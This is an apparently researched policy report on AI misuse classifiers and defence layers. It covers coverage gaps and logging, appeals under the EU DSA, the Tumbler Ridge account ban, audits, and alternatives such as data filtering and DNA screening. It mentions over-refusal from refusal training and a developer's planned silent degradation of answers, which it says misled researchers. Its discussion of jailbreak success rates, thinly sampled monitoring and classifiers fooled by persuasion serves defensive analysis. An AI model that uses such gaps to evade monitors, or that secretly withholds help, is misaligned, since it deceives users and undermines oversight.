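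Exemptions tend to accumulate in this way because adding one solves an immediate problem, while removing one risks a complaint from an important user. Even a small number of exempt accounts can matter a lot. Cross-check covered a small share of Facebook's users, but many of them had enormous audiences, so their posts probably made up a much larger share of what people saw. Similarly, 10,000 employees of a life sciences company are a tiny share of Claude's users but may ask a substantial share of its advanced biology questions. Developers should therefore measure coverage as the share of relevant requests that the classifier checks, rather than the share of all traffic.

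Facebook's ranking system also failed to demote some harmful posts, including misinformation from repeat offenders, according to an internal report that The Verge described in March 2022. Engineers noticed the problem in October 2021, when views of such posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, but they couldn't find the cause at first and fixed it only in March 2022. The fault dated from 2019 but went unnoticed until it had a visible effect.

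Facebook's engineers could see a rise on a graph because harmful posts are common enough on a social network that a broken safeguard can change the totals. Requests for help with biological weapons are so rare that the totals may look normal even if a classifier has been off for a year, so AI developers have to check that it is running.

### How to find and close the gaps

A developer has to decide in advance what happens if a classifier crashes. The system can send answers unchecked (failing open) or block them and return an error (failing closed). In its February report, Anthropic allowed for both possibilities and expected that harmful answers would rarely get through because of an outage.

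Suppose a classifier is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. Failing open, which lets requests through unchecked, would barely change the average level of protection, but an attacker who noticed the outage could ask dozens of questions before it ended. Failing closed, which blocks all requests, would prevent this but cut off every user for those nine hours. A sensible compromise is to send requests to a weaker model until the classifier is working again, as Fable 5 does with the biology questions it blocks.

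Blocking by default during a crash wouldn't have prevented the contractor gap, because nothing had crashed. The default also has to cover settings that let traffic skip the classifier. The system could release an answer only if it had a classifier's verdict or a valid exemption that named the user and had an expiry date. If the internal flag had expired after 30 days, the gap would have lasted a month at most, unless someone had renewed the flag without checking what it did.

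Developers can also send known harmful test prompts through every route and check that the classifier blocks them. In February 2026, Anthropic was already regularly sending identical sets of prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google cloud platforms that offer Claude, and verifying that all three blocked the same content. These tests didn't reveal the contractor gap, evidently because they didn't include the feedback platforms. A developer could avoid this mistake by compiling its list of routes from records of every computer that runs the model, rather than from a list of products. The tests should also use the same kind of account as the people on that route, since an internal test account may have different settings.

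A few prompts are enough to reveal that a classifier is completely off, but partial failures are harder to find. If 1% of the servers on a route skip the classifier, and each prompt goes to a random server, it takes about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of reaching one of them.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report, recommends keeping logging separate from blocking, so that switching off one leaves the other running. It also suggests that an independent service record every request and that software compare those records with the outputs. In the contractor case, a daily count would have shown many answers and no classifier verdicts, which should have raised an alarm on the first day, even if nobody had asked a harmful question.

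Logs help only if someone or something examines them, and developers often examine just a sample. Anthropic monitors its internal traffic for signs that Claude itself is misbehaving, checking all of some kinds of traffic but only 0.2% of others. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents behind one of the company's raised risk ratings happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if an incident produced 100 suspicious exchanges, there would be only about an 18% chance that the sample included any of them.

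Sampling works well for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. To detect weapons misuse, a developer would do better to run a check that takes little compute, such as a probe, on every exchange and use sampling only to choose which harmless-looking conversations a person should read.

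## Who answers for a classifier's mistakes

The public knows about Anthropic's eleven months without biology classifiers on its feedback platforms only because the company chose to disclose them. Outsiders rarely have a way to find such mistakes or get them corrected. A biologist whose question is wrongly blocked may have nobody to complain to. Someone hurt in an attack that a classifier missed may never learn that a chatbot played a part. Even a correct flag is useless if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Anyone who wants to know how common these failures are has to rely on the developer's own figures.

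Social media users had similar complaints, and after years of pressure they won some formal rights.

### What social media users won

In the 2018 Santa Clara Principles, a group of academics and civil liberties organizations asked platforms to publish how many posts and accounts they removed, tell each affected user what they had removed and why, and let users appeal to someone who had not made the original decision. EFF, a digital rights group that helped write the principles, reported in 2020 that most major platforms had endorsed them but only Reddit had fully implemented them.

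In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted photographs of breast cancer symptoms for an awareness campaign. Instagram's software removed the post for nudity, although the rules allowed nudity for this purpose and the picture included the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Facebook restored the post only after the Oversight Board had taken up the case, and then argued that the Board had nothing left to decide. The Board still ruled on the case in January 2021, and recommended that the company tell users when software had removed their content, let them appeal to a person, and publish how many automated removals it reversed.

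The Board also recommended that Facebook keep checking a representative sample of automated removals. Reviewers can estimate the error rate from such a sample, which they could not do from YouTube's 2020 appeals. If they recheck 1,000 randomly chosen removals and find 50 mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 3.7% and 6.5%.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, made much of this a legal duty for online platforms:

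| Duty | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|
| Reasons | Tell users why it restricted their content or account, and whether software made the decision |
| Complaints | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and never leave the outcome to software alone |
| Outside review | Cooperate in good faith with independent dispute bodies, whose decisions are not binding |
| Published figures | Report how it uses automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate |

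### Whether appeals correct mistakes

Appeals can make a large difference, judging by what happened when Instagram stopped handling them early in the pandemic. EFF reports that in the first quarter of 2020, Instagram removed about 440,000 posts as terrorist content and restored 690. In the second quarter, with no appeals, it removed more than 380,000 and restored 70. For images it classed as child nudity or sexual exploitation, Instagram restored about 16,200 on appeal in the first quarter and only 10 in the second, although removals fell only by half.

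In the same second quarter, however, Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, even though no one had appealed. That was far more than in the first quarter. So a company can find many of its own mistakes without appeals, but users can't count on it to look for them.

Users challenged 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

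People who lose can go to an outside dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which disagreed with the platform in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases it was able to review from April 2025 to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports a rate of 74% across nearly 5,000 reviewed cases in the year to September 2026. Without the scam cases, the rate would still be about 71%, so they don't account for most of the rise. These disputes aren't a random sample, though, so platforms are wrong in far fewer than 74% of all their decisions.

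Users who win a case often gain little. In 72% of its decisions up to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default because the platform never sent it the disputed content. The problem was worst for suspended accounts. The centre could review fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them, and it overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. Its decisions took 65 days on average, a long time for someone who needs the account for work.

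Platforms can also ignore the result. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues examine figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body that employs two of them. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, while Meta did so in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok and in less than 7% of those involving Meta's platforms. The law and the reviewers were the same for both companies, and most of the difference came from the platforms' willingness to cooperate.

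How dispute bodies earn money may also affect their work. Users currently pay nothing, and the platform pays the fee no matter which side wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards handling many cases instead of handling them well.

Regulators can force improvements, though slowly. In November 2026, the Commission made commitments from Meta legally binding, more than two and a half years after opening its case. Meta must let users reach its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks; they previously needed 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the problem of unjustified account bans remains unsolved.

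### Appeals against AI developers

These rights fit chatbots poorly. The DSA's rules on complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person in private. When a classifier blocks an answer, the company hasn't removed anything the user published, so it is doubtful that the user has a right to reasons or an appeal. An account ban looks more like a platform's decision, but the rules still have to cover the service the user was banned from.

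Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act and that the official reporting templates don't always suit such a service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has a broader scope, covering the ChatGPT chat interface, web search, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. It also says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". The two companies' figures are hard to compare because they cover quite different parts of similar products.

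OpenAI will soon have more duties for ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules apply to services that reach about 10% of the EU population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine because 159.1 million people in the EU use its web search. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment, but the question is still open. Even if regulators include it, none of these duties would let a biologist contest a blocked answer. Anthropic has no such extra duties for now because it calculated that its EU audience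 was well below the threshold of 45 million in the six months to October 2025.

Anthropic does accept appeals against account bans. Its published figures for January to June 2026, in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), are:

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | |
| Appeals | 398,000 | 3.5% of bans |
| Successful appeals | 42,000 | 11% of appeals, 0.4% of bans |

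The success rate is much lower than the 30% on social media platforms. Anthropic may ban fewer people by mistake than those platforms do, or it may be less willing to admit mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about six social media services and no chatbots, so it can't help us tell which. If 1% of the bans that nobody appealed were wrong, another 110,000 accounts were banned by mistake. The total number of bans covers every kind of violation, including use of Claude from an unsupported country, so we can learn little from it about any particular classifier.

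More importantly, these figures cover only bans. They leave out researchers whose questions a classifier keeps blocking, who have no similar process for getting a person to reconsider. Someone affected by the invisible restrictions that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 wouldn't know they had been restricted, so they wouldn't know to ask for a review.

A large developer could probably afford to review disputed blocks. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If users appealed 3.5% of those blocks, the same rate at which users appeal Anthropic's bans, reviewers would receive 1,750 appeals a day. At five minutes each, these would take about 146 hours a day, or the work of 18 people. The developer might still struggle to find enough reviewers who know virology. A decision may come too late for the person who appealed, but the developer could use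 it to retrain the classifier and avoid similar mistakes.

### Victims of a missed case

On social media, the target of a threatening post can usually see it and report it. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets people appeal when a platform leaves reported content online. Up to March 2026, these appeals succeeded more often than any other type at Appeals Centre Europe, which disagreed with the platform in 63% of those it reviewed.

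Victims still often fail to get illegal content removed. HateAid, a German organization that supports people attacked online, tested the process on several large platforms. Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, quotes the results in a question to the European Commission titled *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. After HateAid had used every available remedy, platforms had removed only 57% of the illegal content it reported. Its success rate for internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

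Victims of AI misuse have even less information. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's network, the hospital never sees the conversation, so it can't report it. It may not know that the criminal used AI, let alone which company's model. The US Government Accountability Office could show that chatbots would help plan an attack only because its own investigators held the conversations. Real victims mostly depend on the developer or the police to find the evidence, and then have to sue. The law is also unclear about how much a developer owes to people who never used its product.

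### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a local school before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company's software detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not see "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) confirms that staff considered a referral and decided against it.

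The detection software worked, and a more accurate classifier would not have changed the decision that followed. A ban blocks one account but does not protect the people its user may be planning to hurt. This ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. After the police published the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for recognizing banned users had missed.

OpenAI has since changed its process. Its criteria no longer depend on the user mentioning a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun these changes several months earlier and would refer the same account to the police if it found the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of its software's thresholds for violence.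 Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", DW reports.

OpenAI was cautious because too many police referrals would also do harm. According to the news site Seek Your Sounds, the company said that police arriving at a user's home can be distressing. A visit could also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who expect to be reported to police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, even when it could persuade them to get help.

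This is a serious objection because attackers are rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack, and 0.01% of the others write something violent enough to worry a reviewer. If the company reported everyone who worried its reviewers, it would report 50,000 harmless people to the police. Even if the reports included all 50 attackers, only about one in 1,000 would be correct.

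That is a good argument against routine referral, but a weaker one against referring the few cases that trained staff find most alarming. In Tumbler Ridge, people had already read the conversations and thought about calling the police. We can't know whether a call would have prevented the attack. A company could reduce mistaken visits by asking outside experts for an urgent opinion and by giving the police only what they need to judge the danger. It should also publish how many accounts it considered for referral, how many it referred and how many of those the police took seriously. Without these numbers, the public can't tell whether the new criteria are too loose or still too strict.

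The law already requires companies to act on some flags. US companies must report child sexual abuse material they discover to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. The US has no equally general rule for users who seem likely to commit violence. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life, but it is uncertain whether this applies to private chats.

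British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, claiming that the company should have warned the police. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, the company went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce certain documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). For now, the public account of what the reviewers saw comes mostly from OpenAI.

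### Checking the developer's figures

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and it sets and can change the thresholds it uses to judge its models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold.

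The company may have good reasons for the change. "Significantly help" is vague, and a company may learn from experience that it set a threshold in the wrong place. But when a company writes the standard it is judged by, readers can't easily tell whether it corrected the standard or relaxed it for convenience. After changing a threshold, a developer should publish its verdict under both the old and the new wording at least once.

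Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of these reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, and thezvi thinks it should do so next time at the latest. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft, with access to internal documents and messages. In 24 minutes, Claude found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, but a Claude model may share blind spots with the models it is assessing, and it belongs to the company whose report it is checking.

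METR conducted an earlier, more demanding outside review of the part of the February 2026 report about AI automating research. METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's rating of "very low" risk, though it still agreed with the rating because of other evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Anthropic gave METR non-public material and answered more than two dozen of its questions, and METR expected the company to revise the report. The review didn't cover the biology classifiers, so it couldn't have revealed that they were not running on the feedback platforms.

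Outside auditing should soon become more common. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had committed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under a voluntary agreement with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what those standards require.

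California and the EU have binding rules, but they largely let developers choose their own safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and summarize their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents to the state. An accidental gap in classifier coverage with no known harm, like the one at Anthropic, probably wouldn't qualify.

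The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail and calls for outside evaluations in most cases, but the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and the public may receive only a summary. Neither the Act nor the code requires a blocking classifier, sets a minimum detection rate or makes developers publish how many harmful requests their classifiers miss.

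### How much developers need to keep secret

Developers have good reason not to publish everything. Anthropic left some passages out of its 2025 pilot risk report because they could directly help people misuse its models, and others because they were commercially sensitive. It showed the full text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the omissions were justified.

The danger of misuse justifies withholding working jailbreaks, exact thresholds and lists of the questions a classifier tends to miss. It may also limit what a developer can tell a blocked user, because an attacker who learns which sentence triggered the classifier can rewrite it, and could use appeals to find out what the classifier blocks. The developer can reduce this risk by naming only the broad category in its notice, allowing each account only a few appeals and delaying its replies. Honest users would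 get less explanation than they might like, but a person would still review their case.

Summary figures are much less useful to attackers. Nobody can get past a classifier by knowing how often it wrongly blocks virologists, what share of relevant traffic it covers or how long the company took to block a past jailbreak. Anthropic has already published how many hours its red-teamers needed to find serious weaknesses, so it evidently thinks releasing such numbers can be worth the risk.

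The commercial argument against disclosure is stronger for one company acting alone than for the whole industry. Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors led to embarrassing headlines, while competitors that published nothing comparable avoided them. A company can therefore appear safer by looking less carefully or by saying less about what it finds. Requiring every developer to publish the same basic figures would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing.

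Auditors bound by confidentiality could check the details that are too dangerous to publish, as METR did for part of Anthropic's report. But an auditor who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions. Having a regulator choose the auditor would help, as would requiring the developer to publish the auditor's summary unedited. The auditor also needs enough access to look for problems the developer hasn't mentioned, including models and platforms missing from the developer's list.

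## What other layers of protection add

Developers also have safeguards that don't depend on scoring conversations. They can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, check who their customers are, or help DNA suppliers recognize dangerous orders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists 21 measures against biological misuse, including classifiers, in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The other measures all have gaps too, but many of those gaps differ from the classifier's.

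### Removing dangerous material from training data

A model can't easily explain something it never learned, so before training, a developer can filter out documents about dangerous subjects, such as turning a pathogen into a weapon. The filter is often a classifier itself, so it makes false positives and false negatives. Suppose a collection has 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 0.1% of the others would leave 1,000 dangerous ones and delete about 10 million harmless ones, many of them probably about biology.

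*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes this approach as promising. It may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Removing knowledge after training, known as unlearning, is much less durable. Researchers have reversed it by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples.

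Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that removing some material from Claude's training data had somewhat reduced the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 still had plenty of biological skill, scoring 0.603 on a test of creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic also thought that a sophisticated attacker with the model's files could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning.

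The main advantage of keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is that the protection applies however people reach the model, including through routes the classifier doesn't cover. Rewording a question won't recover the knowledge either, although a model that can search the web may find some of it.

However, someone has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, so the training data filter and the classifier could both miss the same new weapon. A model may also work out something dangerous by combining harmless documents. Filters can also fail through ordinary mistakes. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an incident in its training data filtering.

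Removing knowledge from a model also affects people who would use that knowledge well, because much of what helps an attacker also helps a vaccine developer. A company can switch off a classifier for a verified scientist, but that won't restore the knowledge removed from the model.

### Refusal training

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum includes refusal training in its published safety framework. In this training, the developer shows the model examples of good refusals, then rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Some developers also search for attacks that work and train the model to resist them.

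Refusal training alone does little to stop a determined attacker. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, a model with refusal training but no classifiers refused only 14% of jailbreak attempts. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers routinely find new methods that work on new models.

Refusal training is more useful against people who ask plainly, and it can still work when a classifier is missing. The protected model also reads the whole conversation and may recognize a harm that the classifier's rules don't cover. With both safeguards, an attacker has to disguise a request well enough to pass the classifier, keep it clear enough for the model to understand, and still get the model to answer.

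Refusal training needs no separate system, but it can make a model refuse harmless requests. The Frontier Model Forum points out that outright refusals may also encourage attackers to vary their approach and make their misuse harder to detect. It suggests that monitoring could sometimes replace refusal. That might be sensible for a minor scam, but would be reckless for a request that could give someone the last missing step in making a biological weapon.

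### Identity checks and tiered access

Tiered access gives people more of a model's abilities when the developer knows more about them. The developer then doesn't have to use the same classifier threshold for a vaccine company and an anonymous stranger. A developer can also release a new model to a small, closely monitored group first, or block users in countries under sanctions.

Identity checks can make account bans more effective. In tests of Anthropic's 2026 classifier system, red-teamers found about one serious weakness per 200,000 attempts. If a company banned each account after 100 suspicious attempts, an attacker would need about 2,000 accounts to find one. Those accounts would cost $200 if each required only a 10-cent email account, but $100,000 if each required a $50 stolen identity.

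The prices are invented, and the rate comes from a test that found only one serious weakness. The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker who gets a working jailbreak from someone else and needs only one account.

There seems to be little public evidence on how many attackers these checks stop. People can use stolen identities or hide their location, and sanctions lists don't match the real threats very closely. An attacker who works at a respectable laboratory might pass every check. The checks also require honest users to hand over personal information, and some who need to stay anonymous will lose access.

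### How Anthropic changed its mind about offline monitoring

In May 2025, Anthropic gave two main reasons for monitoring conversations after they happened. It could discover jailbreaks that people were really using and measure how often new ones appeared. The company expected these monitors could outperform blocking classifiers because they had more time and compute. By February 2026 it had changed its mind, writing that it hadn't found the measure "actionable enough to prioritize".

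In June, Anthropic began using self-assessment, in which Claude reviews each conversation after answering. Zhang and colleagues say this method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped improve the company's other classifiers. 凤凰网 reports that in September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money.

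Anthropic has also extended monitoring to most of its staff's previously unmonitored work with AI agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. This monitoring is mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the models rather than by customers.

The two judgements conflict less than they may appear to. In February, Anthropic wrote about biological weapons, for which a monitor might run for years without a real case to find. Its best-known successes since then involve child abuse and fraud, which are far more common. The method also improved, because self-assessment uses the abilities of the company's strongest models and takes little extra compute.

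Large-scale misuse is easier to find because one account collects many flags. At the detection and false-positive rates measured on Claude Fable 5 (78% and 1%), a customer with 100,000 harmful conversations would receive about 78,000 flags. Someone with three harmful conversations would receive two or three, about as many as an honest user with 300 conversations. Urgency scores should help reviewers distinguish these two users, but nobody has shown that the method would find a lone person planning a biological attack.

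O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that in self-assessment, the model checking the conversation is the same one an attacker may have just fooled. A small separate classifier may understand less, but it is isolated from whatever persuaded Claude to cooperate. Claude also learned to write its self-assessments from a stronger model, so it may miss the same things that model does. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't get around by persuasion.

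Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and it can't easily cover business customers whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their conversations. In November 2026, the company opened a public test of a tool for these customers. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. It should be most useful against a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen key, because the customer wants to find them too.

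### People who investigate

A human reviewer can recognize a danger that nobody wrote into the rules, or notice that an alarming message comes from a novelist. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators work out what a suspicious user was doing and, if they can, who is behind the account. They ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to strengthen the safeguards.

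Reviewers mostly see conversations that software has flagged, so they usually miss whatever the software didn't flag. Reading random samples rarely turns up uncommon harms.

Leads from outside are more useful because they don't depend on the classifier. Anthropic also gets information from intelligence partners and public sources, and it learned from a tip that contractors had obtained an API key. The people who follow up these leads need expertise and time, and they have to read private conversations. They can also misjudge a relevant conversation after reading it, as OpenAI's reviewers may have done before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

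### Bounties, threat intelligence and repair

Bounties and fast repairs help keep a classifier effective as attackers adapt. Anthropic also searches for leaked API keys, which can reveal a way around the classifier that people hunting for jailbreaks would probably never find.

Bounties are cheap for a large developer. Paying for ten universal jailbreaks a year at Anthropic's top rate of $45,000 would cost $450,000. Fixing the jailbreaks can be harder, because the quickest fix may also block many harmless requests. Anthropic says it considers the effect on legitimate users, how widely known the jailbreak is, and how good the resulting answers are when deciding how and when to respond.

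This layer has the same blind spots as the classifier if the bounty covers only questions that the classifier is meant to block. It also does little when the classifier isn't running, so a repair that took one day instead of ten would have made no difference on the contractor platforms.

### Withholding a model or using a weaker one

A developer can avoid depending on a classifier by not releasing a dangerous model to the public. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to a few organizations, which used it to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. The limited release also let Anthropic watch how people used the model. Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the public. According to ai.rud.is, it has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader blocking classifiers.

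Withholding a model protects against almost every kind of classifier failure while it lasts. But it keeps the model from people who would use it well, and others can gain access anyway, as contractors did with Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The benefit also shrinks when other developers catch up. One blogger, at ai.rud.is, thinks the open-weight model GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, keeping Mythos 5 private achieves much less.

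Sending risky requests to a weaker model gives less protection because the classifier decides which requests to send, and anything it misses still goes to the strong model. But false positives do less harm than they would with refusals. If a weaker answer costs a biologist $10 worth of time and a refusal costs $100, the developer can accept ten times as many false positives for each harmful request it catches.

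Some developers have considered making answers worse without telling the user. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an experimental technique called tar pitting and warns that it could severely mislead honest researchers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes how many in the field were outraged to learn that Anthropic planned hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI development. They objected partly because the company was withholding its newest capabilities from work like theirs.

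### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. This screening can stop an attacker whether the instructions came from a jailbroken chatbot, an unguarded model or a textbook.

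Incomplete coverage is a serious weakness of order screening. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that screening was not legally required and that some suppliers didn't do it. Suppose the suppliers that screen have 80% of the market and catch 95% of the dangerous orders they receive. They would stop 76% of all dangerous orders if attackers chose suppliers at random, but an attacker could look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

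The databases are also incomplete. A new kind of weapon might be missing from both a supplier's database and a classifier's constitution, so the two safeguards could still fail together. Suppliers have to pay for the checks, and honest scientists may wait longer for their orders.

Other defences outside AI include vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens, checking buyers of specialized equipment and regulating automated laboratories that accept remote orders. Most of these do nothing against cyberattacks, which need no special materials. The closest equivalent for cyberattacks is fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

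### Comparing the layers

The table rates how much each layer could help with five kinds of classifier failure. "Common cause" means a weakness that can defeat several safeguards at once, such as a disguise that fools every model reading the text. The ratings are rough judgements, because developers have published few tests of most of these layers.

| Layer | Wrong threshold | Adapting attacker | Unseen harm | Common cause | Missing coverage |
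|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing training data | Some | Much | Little | Some | Much |
| Refusal training | Some | Little | Some | Little | Some |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Much | Some | Little | Some | Some |
| Account and offline monitoring | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Human review | Much | Little | Some | Some | Little |
| Bounties, threat intelligence and repair | Little | Much | Little | Some | Some |
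| Withholding the model | Much | Much | Much | Much | Some |
| Routing to a weaker model | Much | Little | Little | Little | Little |
| Screening DNA orders | Some | Some | Little | Much | Much |

Harms that nobody has anticipated are the hardest to guard against without withholding the model, because most of the other layers depend on someone having described the danger in advance. The best alternative is a person or a model with enough judgement to recognize a new danger, but neither does so reliably.

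Monitoring gets a low rating as protection against gaps in classifier coverage because the same fault can switch off both the classifier and the monitoring, as it did on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Monitoring would deserve a better rating at a developer that kept logging separate from blocking.

The ratings can't simply be added together, because two layers may stop the same attackers.

### Evidence on combined defences

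Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. The figure comes from developers' own reports about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model to follow, and covers major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It therefore does not estimate how often people can get help with weapons from models behind today's best classifiers.

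Repeated attempts can quickly defeat a fairly good defence. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 6.7% per attempt would give an attacker a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. However, the reported success rate had been falling slightly.

The figure doesn't show how much each layer contributed. To measure that, a developer would have to attack the same system several times, with a different layer removed each time. Sharma and colleagues compared a model with and without classifiers, and Bayoumi and colleagues tested several combinations of defences on small models. Similar tests of complete systems at large AI companies would be much more informative, especially if the attackers could adapt to each version.

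The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards that fail independently, but it doesn't say which combination is best. It considers their resistance to new attacks an open research question. Another of its reports describes early work on estimating the risk that remains when several safeguards operate together. These estimates could improve safety cases, provided developers measure how much the safeguards' failures overlap instead of assuming they don't.

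GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review published in August 2026, covers five practices: filtering training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control and testing before release. Developers use test results to decide how to release a model and which safeguards it needs, so a mistake in testing can weaken every later layer. If the tests underestimate a model's skill in biology, the developer may choose weaker classifiers, looser access rules and less monitoring.

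### Open-weight models

A company can run classifiers and monitor accounts only while people use the model through its service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those safeguards and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

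Some evidence suggests that removing dangerous training data gives open-weight models more durable protection than other methods. But Bengio and colleagues describe protections for these models as immature overall. Defences outside the model still work. For example, a DNA supplier can reject a dangerous order whichever model the customer used.

The best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025, and the gap had been shrinking. When a company releases a model with a new dangerous ability, the model's classifier may at first be the main obstacle to misuse. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears nine months later, attackers can switch to it. The delay could still save many lives if governments and DNA suppliers used it to strengthen their defences.

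Anthropic believed that its February risk rating for known biological and chemical weapons would also hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. But developers of open-weight models can't fully adopt those practices, because they can't make people who download a model run a classifier with it.

Open-weight models are still useful to defenders because researchers can study them closely, and scientists can use them for work that other models wrongly block. They are also harder for some people to misuse than others, since the largest ones need expensive hardware to run. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add their own classifiers, though a determined attacker can choose a company that doesn't.

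### Better classifiers or more defences elsewhere?

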